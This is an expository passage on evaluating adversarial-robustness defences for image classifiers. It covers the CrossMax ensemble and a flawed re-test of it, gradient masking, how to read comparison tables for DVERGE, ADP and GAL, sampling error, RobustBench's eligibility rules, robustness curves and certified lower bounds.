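| 5 | 2, 20, 0 | −18, 0, −20 | −18, 0, −16 |

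The third-highest values are 0 for cat, −2 for dog and −3 for ship, so CrossMax picks cat. Averaging the raw scores would give dog 7.2 and cat 5.6, because the fifth layer's score of 20 outweighs the rest. This is the weakness that CrossMax is meant to remove. (Averaging probabilities would also have picked cat here, at about 0.71.)

The same example shows why CrossMax is hard to attack with gradients. Step 1 subtracts each layer's highest score, which sets cat to 0 in the four layers that rank it first, so the final score for cat is 0 and stays there under any small change. The score for dog depends only on layer 3, and the score for ship only on layers 1 and 3, so layers 2, 4 and 5 don't affect the gradient. If the attack raises layer 3's value for dog from −2 to just above −1, layer 1's value becomes the third-highest. The gradient for dog then no longer depends on layer 3, so it does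 nothing to keep layer 3's value where the attack moved it.

With five layers and no exact ties, any class that three layers rank first wins. In such cases CrossMax gives the same answer as a majority vote, and it shares some of the vote's flat spots.

### What the defence's designers reported

Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a large network, ResNet-152, that had already learned to classify ImageNet, and trained it further on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They measured robust accuracy at 8/255 with the random version of AutoAttack. Without any adversarial training, the results were:

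| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One network with the stacked input | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Its layers combined with CrossMax | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three snapshots from one training run, combined with CrossMax | 68.0% | 47.7% |
| Three layer ensembles from separate runs, combined again | 71.9% | 48.2% |

Brief adversarial training with a single-step attack raised the last version's figures to 78.1% and 51.3%, compared with 73.7% and 42.7% for the best models on the RobustBench leaderboard. A method that beat those models with little or no adversarial training would have been a major advance.

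The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images, so sampling error is about seven points either way, more than the 4.4-point lead over the best model. The third row is more suspicious, because snapshots from the last three passes of one training run are nearly the same network, and an image that fools one should usually fool the others. Yet combining them raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 27 points. Fort and Lakshminarayanan themselves found the size of such gains somewhat surprising, and gradient masking by the combining rule would explain them.

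Ensemble Everything Everywhere does consider gradient masking. In a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training, replacing the last step of CrossMax with an ordinary average reduced accuracy under attack from 57.8% to 39.1%. The paper argues that accidental masking would have caused a larger drop. But one would also expect a drop of this size if CrossMax masked part of the gradient and the random noise masked more of it in both versions.

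### Interpretable gradients as evidence

The pictures in the paper were probably more persuasive than the numbers. An attack on an ordinary network changes the image in ways that look like random noise. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan followed their model's gradient towards a chosen class, the changes made sense to a person. A pear gained a dividing edge and became two apples, and a white cloud became a snowy mountain. Starting from a plain grey square, the same procedure produced recognisable objects. They proposed an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", that a model whose adversarial examples typically look meaningful to people will also be robust.

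Earlier research gave this some support. Adversarially trained networks were known to have interpretable gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found them in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, a quite different method, and suggested that all robust classifiers may have them. But even if they do, interpretable gradients don't guarantee that a model is robust. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that networks adversarially trained with a small perturbation limit have interpretable gradients although their robustness is not high.

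In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested whether interpretable gradients imply robustness by training networks to have such gradients without adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a standard ResNet-18 had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their versions had between 7.5% and 24.0%, depending on how they chose the target gradients, and an adversarially trained one had 37.6%. Zhang and colleagues, who re-tested Ensemble Everything Everywhere, cite this work to support the point that interpretable gradients need not imply robustness, though Ganz and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Their results suggest that interpretable gradients are a sign of some robustness, but even 24.0% is far below 72%.

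In the defence paper, Fort and Lakshminarayanan also produced recognisable pictures by attacking seven undefended ImageNet classifiers, adding noise and random shifts during the attack and building the perturbation from several resolutions. Their defence uses the same techniques, so its gradients might look meaningful whether or not the model is robust. The pictures also needed large changes, up to 128/255 in the pear and cloud examples. They show where the gradient leads over a long distance, and a model can still have adversarial examples within 8/255 that its gradient doesn't reveal.

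### How the accuracy fell

Zhang and colleagues first looked for signs that the existing attack was failing. It passed only 60% of its planted-example tests, far below the 95% that Zimmermann and colleagues require, and plots of the loss surface showed the spikes and the dip described earlier. They then strengthened the attack in stages. These are the corrected results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy left | Fall |
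|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | |
| Long PGD run | 54.0% | 7.8 |
| Transfer from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 21.4 |
| Averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 5.1 |
| Further tuning | 11.3% | 16.2 |
| Best of two attacks for each image | 10.9% | 0.4 |

In the second row, plain PGD beat AutoAttack by almost eight points. That alone is a warning sign, because AutoAttack includes two improved forms of PGD and plain PGD shouldn't normally beat it.

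Removing CrossMax from the copy had the largest effect. In the example with five layers, an attack on the average of the scores gets a gradient from every layer at every step, while an attack on CrossMax gets one from only two layers. The attack also has to continue after it fools the copy, because in this example the average already favours dog when only one layer is wrong, but the real defence changes its answer only after two more layers have switched.

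The copy still had the random noise, shifts and colour changes, so the attack averaged the gradient over random draws of them, which removed another five points. The order of the steps affects how much each seems to contribute, so averaging might have removed more or fewer points if it had come first.

A tester who stopped at that point would have dealt with both known obstacles, the combining rule and the randomness, but would have reported 27.5%, two and a half times the final figure. Tuning then lowered the figure by another 16 points, so it is worth adjusting an attack further after fixing its obvious faults. Keeping the better of two attacks for each image hardly helped, so the two must have failed on mostly the same images. A different kind of attack might still succeed on some of them.

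On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% under AutoAttack to 13.6% under the re-test's attack. The first figure nearly matches the 47.85% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported for a single layer ensemble with light adversarial training. The re-test did not cover the combination of three such ensembles that gave the headline results, so the 78% and 10.9% figures come from different models.

### Perturbations that grew with every round

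The first version of the re-test, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), appeared in November 2024 with lower figures:

| Dataset | Accuracy under AutoAttack | After the attack, first version | After the attack, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 4% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 1% | 13.6% |

Fort found the mistake by reading the original code after his own version of the attack, which tracked the perturbation size, failed to reproduce the results. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports that Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024 and that Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later. This was around the time of the NeurIPS conference, where Fort and Lakshminarayanan had a workshop poster on the defence. The corrected version appeared in February 2025 under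 a new title, with thanks to Fort for finding the error.

The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds, and each round started from the image that the previous one had produced. The PGD function clipped every step correctly, to within ε of the image it received. But from the second round on, it received an image that the attack had already changed. If $x^{(0)}$ is the original and $x^{(r)}$ the image after round $r$, the code enforced

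$$\|x^{(r)} - x^{(r-1)}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{which guarantees only} \qquad \|x^{(n)} - x^{(0)}\|_\infty \le n\varepsilon.$$

The code should have enforced $\|x^{(r)} - x^{(0)}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ in every round. With $\varepsilon = 8$, a pixel that starts at brightness 100 can then never exceed 108. The faulty code let it reach 108 in the first round, 116 in the second and 124 in the third.

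When Fort ran the code, the largest change to a pixel was 8/255 after one round, about 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds could raise it to 160/255. One of his images has an easily visible change of about 83/255.

Changes of that size make the result worthless for measuring robustness at 8/255. At a limit of 160/255, as at the 0.5 in the codes ensemble's evaluation, no classifier can have a worst-case accuracy above 10% on CIFAR-10 or 1% on CIFAR-100. The accuracies of 4% and 1% in the first version are therefore about what the same code might have produced against a truly robust model. The only valid evidence against the defence came from images that the model misclassified while the changes were still within 8/255.

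Most of the errors described so far weaken the attack, but the accuracy measured under a weak attack is still a valid upper bound on worst-case accuracy. An attack that exceeds the perturbation limit doesn't give a valid bound, because it uses images that aren't allowed, and the measured accuracy may be lower than the true worst-case accuracy. A low accuracy figure therefore needs checking as much as a high one, though a tester who set out to break a defence has less reason to doubt a low one.

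### A separate program to check the result

Reading the PGD function would not have exposed this bug, since every line of it was correct. A check inside the attack could have missed it too, if it had compared each round's output with the same wrong starting image. The safe procedure is to save the adversarial images and check them with a program that shares no code with the attack. Zhang and colleagues describe a separate checking script of this kind in the corrected version. Such a program should:

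1. Load the original images and labels directly from the dataset, and match each saved image to its original.
2. Compute the largest change to any pixel and reject every image that exceeds ε. It should also confirm that all values lie between 0 and 1.
3. Load the defence as its designers released it, with CrossMax, the noise and everything else that the attack may have removed or replaced.
4. Classify the saved images and compute robust accuracy from those predictions alone, counting a rejected image as lost only if the defence already misclassifies the original.

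The second step would have caught the bug, since the changes were nearly twice the limit after only two rounds. It needs a tolerance of perhaps a millionth, because 32-bit rounding can put a correctly clipped pixel slightly over the limit. Saving the images as ordinary picture files avoids this problem. A limit of 8/255 is a whole number of brightness steps, so rounding each pixel to the nearest step can't push it past the limit. But a very delicate adversarial example may no longer fool the model after rounding, so the tester has to classify the rounded images rather than rely on the earlier predictions.

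The third step matters whenever the attack works on a simplified copy, as it did here.

For random defences, the fourth step needs to be repeated with new random draws. An attack that tries many candidates and keeps the one with the most errors partly selects for lucky draws, so scoring the winner on the same draws would make the defence look weaker than it is. Such effects can be large. For a single layer ensemble on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, Ensemble Everything Everywhere lists 30.1% accuracy after AutoAttack's last attack but 46.3% as the final result. The gap likely arises because AutoAttack accepts a single chance error as a success and stops too early, a weakness Buntender pointed out. Counting chance errors would make the 30.1% too low, and stopping early would make the 46.3% too high.

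Publishing the images and the checking program lets anyone repeat the test in minutes without running or understanding the attack. Fort had to rebuild the attack and then examine code in a private repository. With the saved images, he could have found the error by subtracting one set of pixels from another.

### What the defence's designers can still claim

In a January 2025 note, Fort argues that the defence keeps meaningful robustness when attacks stay within the limit. He attacked a stronger version that combines all 54 layers of the network, whereas Zhang and colleagues had used a version based on a public demonstration. In his preliminary result on CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack was more than 20%. That is well above the 1% in the first re-test and, given the different models, may be compatible with the corrected 13.6%. But it is an upper bound from a single attack, and it is less than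 half of the 48% to 51% reported in the original paper.

The defence may well retain some robustness, since an undefended network usually has none at 8/255, but the claim that it matches or beats the best adversarially trained models no longer has good support. Nobody seems to have published an adaptive attack on the largest version, which scored 78%, but that figure depends on the same AutoAttack evaluation and on two layers of CrossMax. *Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (Jabary, 2025), a master's thesis that tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with the designers' code, concludes that robustness with no trade-off remains out of reach without adversarial training.

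Fort also argues that some successful attacks within the limit change what people see. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images with a short list of classes to choose from. Most mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the model had. If the picture looks like a road to people, it seems unfair to call the model's answer an error.

This is a reasonable objection to the 8/255 limit on tiny images, but two pictures and a restricted choice of answers aren't enough to tell how often it applies. It is unlikely to explain most of the lost accuracy. If an attacker could make most CIFAR-10 images look like another class within 8/255, the best adversarially trained models could hardly keep 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. A tester could check this by showing people a random sample of the successful adversarial images, mixed with unmodified ones, and asking them to choose among all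 the classes.

Fort wrote his note in response to the first version of the re-test, before the corrected figures appeared. ML Anthology, an online bibliography of machine-learning papers, lists a 2026 paper he co-wrote on using extra computation to gain robustness, but no reply to the corrected re-test.

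## Reading a comparison table and judging what robustness is left

Most people meet results like these as rows in a table, with one defence above another. The main table in *MORA*, by Yu and colleagues, is a good one to practise on because it gives two accuracies for each ensemble, one before and one after a stronger attack. These four rows are for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.01, and all the ensembles average their members' probabilities:

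| Ensemble | Members | Nominal | Strongest attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 29.1% | 0.3% | 28.8 |
| GAL | 8 | 56.3% | 27.4% | 28.9 |
| DVERGE | 5 | 55.7% | 39.5% | 16.2 |
| DVERGE | 8 | 59.6% | 55.6% | 4.0 |

The nominal column gives the starting accuracy, and the difference column shows how many points the strongest attack removed. ADP and GAL lost almost the same number of points, but that was 99% of ADP's nominal accuracy and about half of GAL's. The remaining accuracy is therefore the column to read first, though it is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The small drop for eight-member DVERGE means only that the stronger attack found few extra errors.

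The ranking also changes. Eight-member GAL is slightly ahead of five-member DVERGE by nominal accuracy but 12 points behind under the strongest attack, so someone choosing between them on the nominal figures would have picked the weaker one.

### Where the nominal figures come from

The nominal figures must come from later tests, although the word "nominal" suggests that the defences' designers published them. GAL's designers tested it only against black-box attackers, so they had no white-box figure to publish. For three-member ADP, Pang and colleagues reported 48.4%, not the nominal 29.1%.

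This matters because the difference column depends on the starting point. Yang and colleagues had already tested GAL and DVERGE in 2020, with 50 steps of PGD from five random starts on 1,000 images, and averaged the results over three trained copies of each ensemble:

| Ensemble | Members | Nominal in *MORA* | Yang and colleagues' PGD | Strongest attack in *MORA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 8 | 56.3% | 38.8% | 27.4% |
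| DVERGE | 5 | 55.7% | 47.7% | 39.5% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 59.6% | 56.5% | 55.6% |

Measured from the 2020 figures, GAL's drop is 11 points instead of 29, and eight-member DVERGE's is less than one. The 2020 figures also put GAL and five-member DVERGE in the right order. The comparison is rough because the two groups may have attacked different trained copies, but it suggests that a reasonably thorough PGD run would have prevented the ranking error.

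Checking that an attack has converged does not ensure that the measured accuracy is right. Yang and colleagues made this check, and going from 50 to 1,000 steps lowered the accuracy of five-member DVERGE by only 0.9 points. Its accuracy under the MORA attack is about ten points lower still.

### ADP's three starting figures

The figures for ADP disagree even more. All of these are for CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.01:

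| Source of the figure | 3 members | 5 members | 8 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, PGD | 48.4% | 44.2% | not reported |
| Yu and colleagues, nominal | 29.1% | 25.1% | 20.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, PGD | 9.3% | 11.2% | 12.7% |

A weak attack is a good explanation for the gap between the first and last rows. Pang and colleagues used the ten small steps that the re-test of ADP later showed to be far too weak. Their results for undefended ensembles also suggest that the attack was weak. Ensembles of three and five undefended networks kept 23.4% and 37.4% accuracy under their PGD attack, but undefended ensembles of the same sizes kept 1.1% and 1.8% under Yang and colleagues' attack. The two groups trained their networks somewhat differently, but an ensemble with no defence should not keep 37% accuracy under a good white-box attack.

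If a table includes an undefended model whose accuracy under attack is well above zero, the attack was probably too weak or the perturbation limit too small to tell the defences apart. In Pang and colleagues' test of five-member ensembles, ADP's accuracy was less than seven points above that of the undefended ensemble.

The middle row remains unexplained. Its 29.1% is close to the 26% that the re-test reached by enlarging Pang and colleagues' ten steps, so a moderately improved attack could account for it. A different copy of the defence could too. Yang and colleagues, for example, had to convert ADP's training code to another software framework before using it. Accuracy also falls with size in Yu and colleagues' figures but rises in Yang and colleagues', which a difference in attack strength alone would not obviously cause.

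The verdict on ADP doesn't depend on why the weak attacks disagree, because the strongest attack in *MORA* left it with 0.3% robust accuracy and the re-test left it with 0%. When strong attacks agree, a disagreement between weak ones is mostly of historical interest.

### Checks before comparing two rows

The perturbation limit is the first thing to check, because a small limit makes a defence look more robust. In Yang and colleagues' test, eight-member DVERGE kept 56.5% accuracy at a limit of 0.01, 26.3% at 0.02 and 10.7% at 0.03. The 56.5% is not directly comparable with the 47% that Mądry and colleagues reported for an adversarially trained network, because they used a limit of 8/255, about three times as large. Even tiny differences can matter near the top of a ranking. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, attaches a note to one entry because the model's designers used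 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

The type of limit has to match too. Some papers limit the straight-line length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) instead of the change to each pixel. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74. Robust accuracy at a length of 0.5, a common choice, is therefore not directly comparable with robust accuracy at 8/255 per pixel.

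Differences in dataset and network size are easier to spot. In Pang and colleagues' tests, the same method under the same attack and limit kept 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 18.3% on CIFAR-100. The early ensemble papers mostly used ResNet-20, a very small network, while many leaderboard entries use WideResNet-28-10, which has more than a hundred times as many weights. Running an ensemble of eight small networks takes eight times as much computation as running one, so a fair comparison is with a single larger network that uses the same computation, which few of these papers include.

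If a table gives both white-box and black-box results, the reader can also compare them to check for gradient masking. At a perturbation limit of 0.02, eight-member ADP kept 4.9% accuracy under Yang and colleagues' white-box attack but only 0.4% under their black-box one, which they took as a sign of obfuscated gradients. Whatever the cause, ADP's true white-box accuracy is at most 0.4%, because a white-box attacker can also run the black-box attack.

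Readers can also check whether each row's attack was designed for that defence. Using one attack throughout makes a table consistent, but it favours the defence that the attack suits worst. MORA exploits the way an ensemble combines its members, so it is a reasonable choice for deterministic ensembles but the wrong one for a defence that masks gradients or uses random draws. The combining rule has to match as well, since changing it moved five-member DVERGE's accuracy under MORA by up to 15 points.

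Finally, the table should include one adversarially trained network, attacked just as hard as the ensembles. Without that row, a reader can see which ensemble is best but not whether any of them is worth using. BAT's results, for example, looked impressive until they were compared with those of its own first member under a better attack.

### How much of a difference is chance

Accuracy under an attack is a share of a sample of images, so it has ordinary sampling error. If the measured share is $p$ and there are $n$ images, the standard error is

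$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side, and a 99% interval about 2.58. In percentage points, the 95% intervals for some common sample sizes are:

| Images | At 50% accuracy | At 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±5.9 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±2.6 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±1.9 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±0.6 |

By this formula, the confidence intervals that Boytsov and colleagues gave for the result described earlier are slightly too narrow. They measured 90.8% accuracy for their most extreme denoiser ensemble on 500 images and reported a 99% confidence interval of ±2.5 points, but that is the 95% interval, and the 99% interval is ±3.3. They also reported ±3.6 for the 18.2% accuracy left by the adaptive attack, where 99% confidence needs about ±4.4. These errors don't affect their argument, because the two accuracies are more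 than 70 points apart, but they would matter in a paper claiming that one defence beats another by three points.

The formula doesn't work at 0% accuracy because it gives an interval of zero width. If an attack fools the model on all 1,000 images tested, the 95% upper limit on the model's accuracy under that attack on similar images is about 0.3%. With 100 images, it is about 3%.

Two defences tested on the same images can be compared more precisely than these intervals suggest, because only the images on which they disagree show which is better. Suppose that, under attack, defence A classifies 600 of 1,000 images correctly and defence B classifies 570 correctly. If only A is right on 80 images and only B is right on 50, the 95% interval for the three-point difference is ±2.2 points, so A is probably ahead under this attack. Treating the two results as separate samples would give ±4.3 points,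 which would make the lead look like chance. Papers rarely report the number of disagreements, but anyone with the saved images can work it out.

Repeated runs of a randomised defence on the same images show how much its accuracy varies through its own randomness, but not how much it would vary on different images. For example, a randomised ensemble might have 50% accuracy on 500 attacked images. If it has an even chance of getting each image right, separate runs will typically differ from the average by about two points, and averaging many runs removes that noise. If it always gets the same 250 images right, every run gives exactly 50% and the spread over ten runs is ±0.0, but a new set of 500 images could still easily give 47% or 53%.

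Repeated runs of an attack have the same limitation. When Yu and colleagues re-ran MORA, the results varied by only about 0.05 points, so the attack's random choices hardly matter. But this spread doesn't measure how much the results depend on the choice of test images. The spread is still useful for comparing two attacks on the same model. For example, MORA's lead of 0.05 points over AutoAttack on an adversarially trained DVERGE ensemble is no larger than the spread, so the two attacks did equally well.

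Two ensembles trained by the same method can also differ in robustness. Yang and colleagues warn that DVERGE varies more than other methods, probably because it picks a network layer at random during training. They average results over three trained copies, which accounts for some of this variation, but most defence papers train only once.

Sampling error is often a smaller problem than a weak attack. On the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, GAL's nominal 56.3% would have a sampling error of about one point either way, but the weak attack made it at least 29 points too high.

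### What RobustBench admits

RobustBench, a leaderboard maintained by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, avoids many of these problems by fixing the dataset, the limit and the attack. It runs AutoAttack on every entry. To make that attack reasonably trustworthy, it accepts only defences whose gradients are generally not zero, that give the same answer every time for the same image, and that don't run an optimisation procedure while classifying. The reasoning is that defences which break these conditions often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. RobustBench makes an exception for defences with concrete mathematical guarantees.

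Several of the ensembles discussed above are therefore ineligible for the leaderboard. The rule against randomness excludes BAT, BARRE, the denoiser ensembles and Ensemble Everything Everywhere. A hard majority vote like EMPIR's would also be ineligible, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Ensembles that average fixed members, such as ADP and DVERGE, are eligible. A defence may be missing from the leaderboard because it is ineligible, because nobody submitted it, or because its designers didn't like the result.

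The leaderboard has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy anyone is known to have measured, which is the one to use. Its maintainers welcome results from adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack's automatic checks raise a warning, partly because designers might otherwise tune their defences to resist AutoAttack. The second column lists 58.50% for one CIFAR-10 entry because its own designers combined AutoAttack with another attack.

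The leading CIFAR-10 models had reached about 74% robust accuracy at 8/255 by 2024, but older methods remain competitive further down the leaderboard. In an April 2026 copy, the models in places 33 to 36 scored between 59.5% and 60.0%, and two of them came from conference papers published in 2019 and 2020. Places 34 and 35 differed by 0.02 points, or two images out of 10,000, which is too small a difference to show which method is better.

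### Robust accuracy as a curve

A leaderboard with one limit can't show what happens at other limits. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that evaluations should report the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. They compute it with attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the model. If $d(x_i)$ is the smallest such change found for image $x_i$, with $d = 0$ for an image the model already gets wrong, the curve is

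$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[d(x_i) > \varepsilon\big].$$

One search per image is enough to draw the whole curve. Each point is still only an upper bound.

No single attack finds the smallest change on every image, so Scionis and colleagues combined several. They ran a pool of attacks on 17 models and recorded each attack's progress every few model evaluations. They then built the combination by repeatedly adding the attack, or extra run of an attack, that gave the most improvement for the computation it used. They tested the combination on 13 other models. With per-pixel limits and 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, it estimated the curve at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of them. At the standard limits alone, AutoAttack was still better by 0.2 points on average.

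The rankings depended heavily on the perturbation limit. When Scionis and colleagues varied the per-pixel limit on ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places. When they varied the limit on straight-line length on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places.

To rank models without choosing a limit, they divide the area under each model's curve by the area for a hypothetical model that resists attacks on each image as well as the best real model in the pool does. On CIFAR-10 with per-pixel limits, a network by Gowal and colleagues scored highest, at 87.7%, ahead of two others at about 84%. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, it had ranked below those two, with 66.5% accuracy against 67.8% for each.

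The area under the curve is the average over the test images of $d$, the smallest change that fools the model, so an image that takes a very large change to fool can make up for several fragile ones. Suppose one model's smallest changes are 2/255 and 20/255 on two test images, and another model's are 9/255 on both. The first model has the larger average, 11/255 against 9/255, but changes of up to 8/255 can fool it on one image and can't fool the second model on either. To compare robustness at 8/255, a reader needs the height of each curve at that limit rather than the area.

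The method also shares the weaknesses of its attacks, which all use gradients. Scionis and colleagues warn that it can't faithfully evaluate defences with obfuscated gradients or non-differentiable parts. A denoiser ensemble would get a curve that looked robust even if its defence was weak. This is less of a concern for the paper's own figures, which cover adversarially trained models.

They also propose a shortcut for rejecting a new defence. If its curve under an attack that takes little compute is already below an established defence's curve under a thorough attack, they conclude that the new defence is less robust and stop testing. Stopping makes sense, since further attacks can only lower the new curve. But the conclusion is a little too strong, because the established defence's curve is also only an upper bound on its robustness. If the thorough attack missed some adversarial examples,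 the established defence could be less robust than the new one.

### What DVERGE keeps

Curves also give the clearest picture of what diversity training achieves. Yang and colleagues measured white-box accuracy on CIFAR-10 at several limits, and included ensembles with adversarial training:

| Training | Members | Clean | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 94.4% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
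| DVERGE | 8 | 91.1% | 56.5% | 26.3% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial | 3 | 77.2% | 69.1% | 59.2% | 48.2% |
| Adversarial | 8 | 79.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE and adversarial | 3 | 81.4% | 71.4% | 59.1% | 44.1% |
| DVERGE and adversarial | 5 | 83.4% | 73.2% | 59.2% | 42.2% |
| DVERGE and adversarial | 8 | 85.0% | 72.3% | 57.8% | 40.8% |

At a limit of 0.01, eight-member DVERGE is far more accurate under attack than an undefended ensemble. This seems to be real robustness, since MORA lowered its accuracy only to 55.6%, the best result against a strong attack among the ensembles without adversarial training. At the customary limit, its accuracy is only 10.7%, and that was measured with PGD, so a stronger attack might lower it further. Yu and colleagues report that at 0.02, most of the ensemble defences they attacked with MORA had accuracy at or near zero.

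Even at 0.01, adversarial training does better by 14 points with eight members, but DVERGE's clean accuracy is about 12 points higher. If both curves are roughly straight between 0 and 0.01, they cross near 0.0045, a little more than one brightness step. DVERGE would therefore be better against a white-box attacker only if that attacker could barely change the image.

DVERGE retains more robustness against black-box attackers, its main target. When the attacker built adversarial examples on undefended ensembles, eight-member DVERGE kept 76.0% accuracy at 0.02 and 65.0% at 0.03, while eight adversarially trained networks kept 76.9% and 74.9%. The curves therefore cross near 0.02 instead of 0.0045. The advantage shrinks if the attacker knows the training method and trains a copy. In that test, DVERGE's accuracy at 0.03 fell to 32.0%. None of these tests included attackers who query the ensemble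 itself.

*Beware the Black-Box* tested ADP on CIFAR-10 against black-box attackers who adapt to the defence, and found that it did slightly worse than an undefended model.

### Adversarially trained ensembles that weaken as they grow

In the last three rows of the table, with both kinds of training, adding members raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy at 0.03, from 44.1% to 40.8%. This decline is odd because people usually add members to make an ensemble stronger. It continues at larger limits, and Yu and colleagues also found it under MORA.

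Yang and colleagues trace the decline to the training objective. Each member $m$ minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{j\neq m} L_{\text{DVERGE}}(m,j) + L_{\text{adv}}(m),$$

where the first part has one term for every other member and the second is the ordinary adversarial-training loss. A member of a three-member ensemble has two diversity terms, and a member of an eight-member ensemble has seven. Adding members therefore shifts the balance from robustness to diversity, unless the designer reduces λ to compensate. When Yang and colleagues halved λ for the eight-member ensemble, clean accuracy fell and robust accuracy at large limits rose, as this explanation predicts.

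Ensembles that use only adversarial training don't weaken as members are added. Going from three members to eight raised their accuracy at 0.03 from 48.2% to 48.9%, but a gain of 0.7 points on 1,000 images is too small to be sure of, and the larger ensemble takes more than twice as much compute to run. Dbouk and Shanbhag's single adversarially trained ResNet-20 kept 45.7% under PGD at nearly the same limit. The two results come from different code, but they suggest that most of the robustness at 0.03 comes from adversarial training, and that combining several small networks adds perhaps three points.

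The combined method does better at small limits. With three members, it beats adversarial training alone by about two points at 0.01, draws level at 0.02 and trails by four points at 0.03. It also has four points more clean accuracy. Whether it is an improvement depends on the size of the attack someone expects, and a table with a single column for 0.01 or for 0.03 would settle the matter in opposite ways. (The two methods also differ in how they make their training examples. Adversarial training alone attacks the whole ensemble, while the combined method attacks each member separately.)

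### Guarantees from below

Every figure so far can only fall as attacks improve. A certified defence comes with a different kind of number. For some images, a mathematical argument proves that no allowed change can alter the correct answer. The share of test images with such a proof is the certified accuracy $C$, and it bounds the worst-case accuracy from below:

$$C \le R^{*} \le R_A.$$

If an ensemble has 40% certified accuracy on a set of images and the strongest attack leaves 55% accuracy, its worst-case accuracy on those images is between 40% and 55%. For the 15% of images in between, nobody has found either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example. Better attacks and better proofs can both narrow this gap.

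Members' proofs can carry over to an ensemble, and the combining rule affects how many images the ensemble is certified on. Suppose each of five members has a proof for 60% of the images. A majority vote is certified on any image where at least three members have proofs. If the proofs are spread evenly, three members have a proof for each image, and the vote is certified on all of them. If all five members have proofs for the same third of the images and only two have proofs for each of the rest, the vote is certified on only that third. Drawing one member at random guarantees an expected accuracy of 60% in both cases, because the chance of drawing a member with a proof, averaged over the images, is 60%.

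A sum of logits can be certified even when most members aren't, because one member's large lead can make up for the others' small ones. In the earlier example, the three members' leads for the true class are 4.60, 0.41 and 0.41 logits. If a proof shows that no allowed change can lower any member's lead by more than 1.5, only the first member is certified, so the majority vote is not. But the leads add up to about 5.4 and can fall by at most 4.5 in total, so the sum of logits is certified.

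A reader should check the conditions of a proof as carefully as the settings of an attack. Each proof holds for one type of limit on the change to an input, and converting the guarantee to another type can weaken it greatly. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, and its usual guarantee covers changes up to a certain straight-line length. On a CIFAR-10 image, a guarantee for a length of 0.5 covers per-pixel changes of only about 2.3/255. Because the guarantee relies on a sample of noisy copies, it also holds only with a stated confidence.

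A lower bound can also show that one defence is more robust than another, which attacks alone cannot do. If defence A has a certified accuracy of 40% and an attack reduces defence B to 35% on the same images at the same perturbation limit, A is more robust than B on those images, and no future attack can reverse the order.
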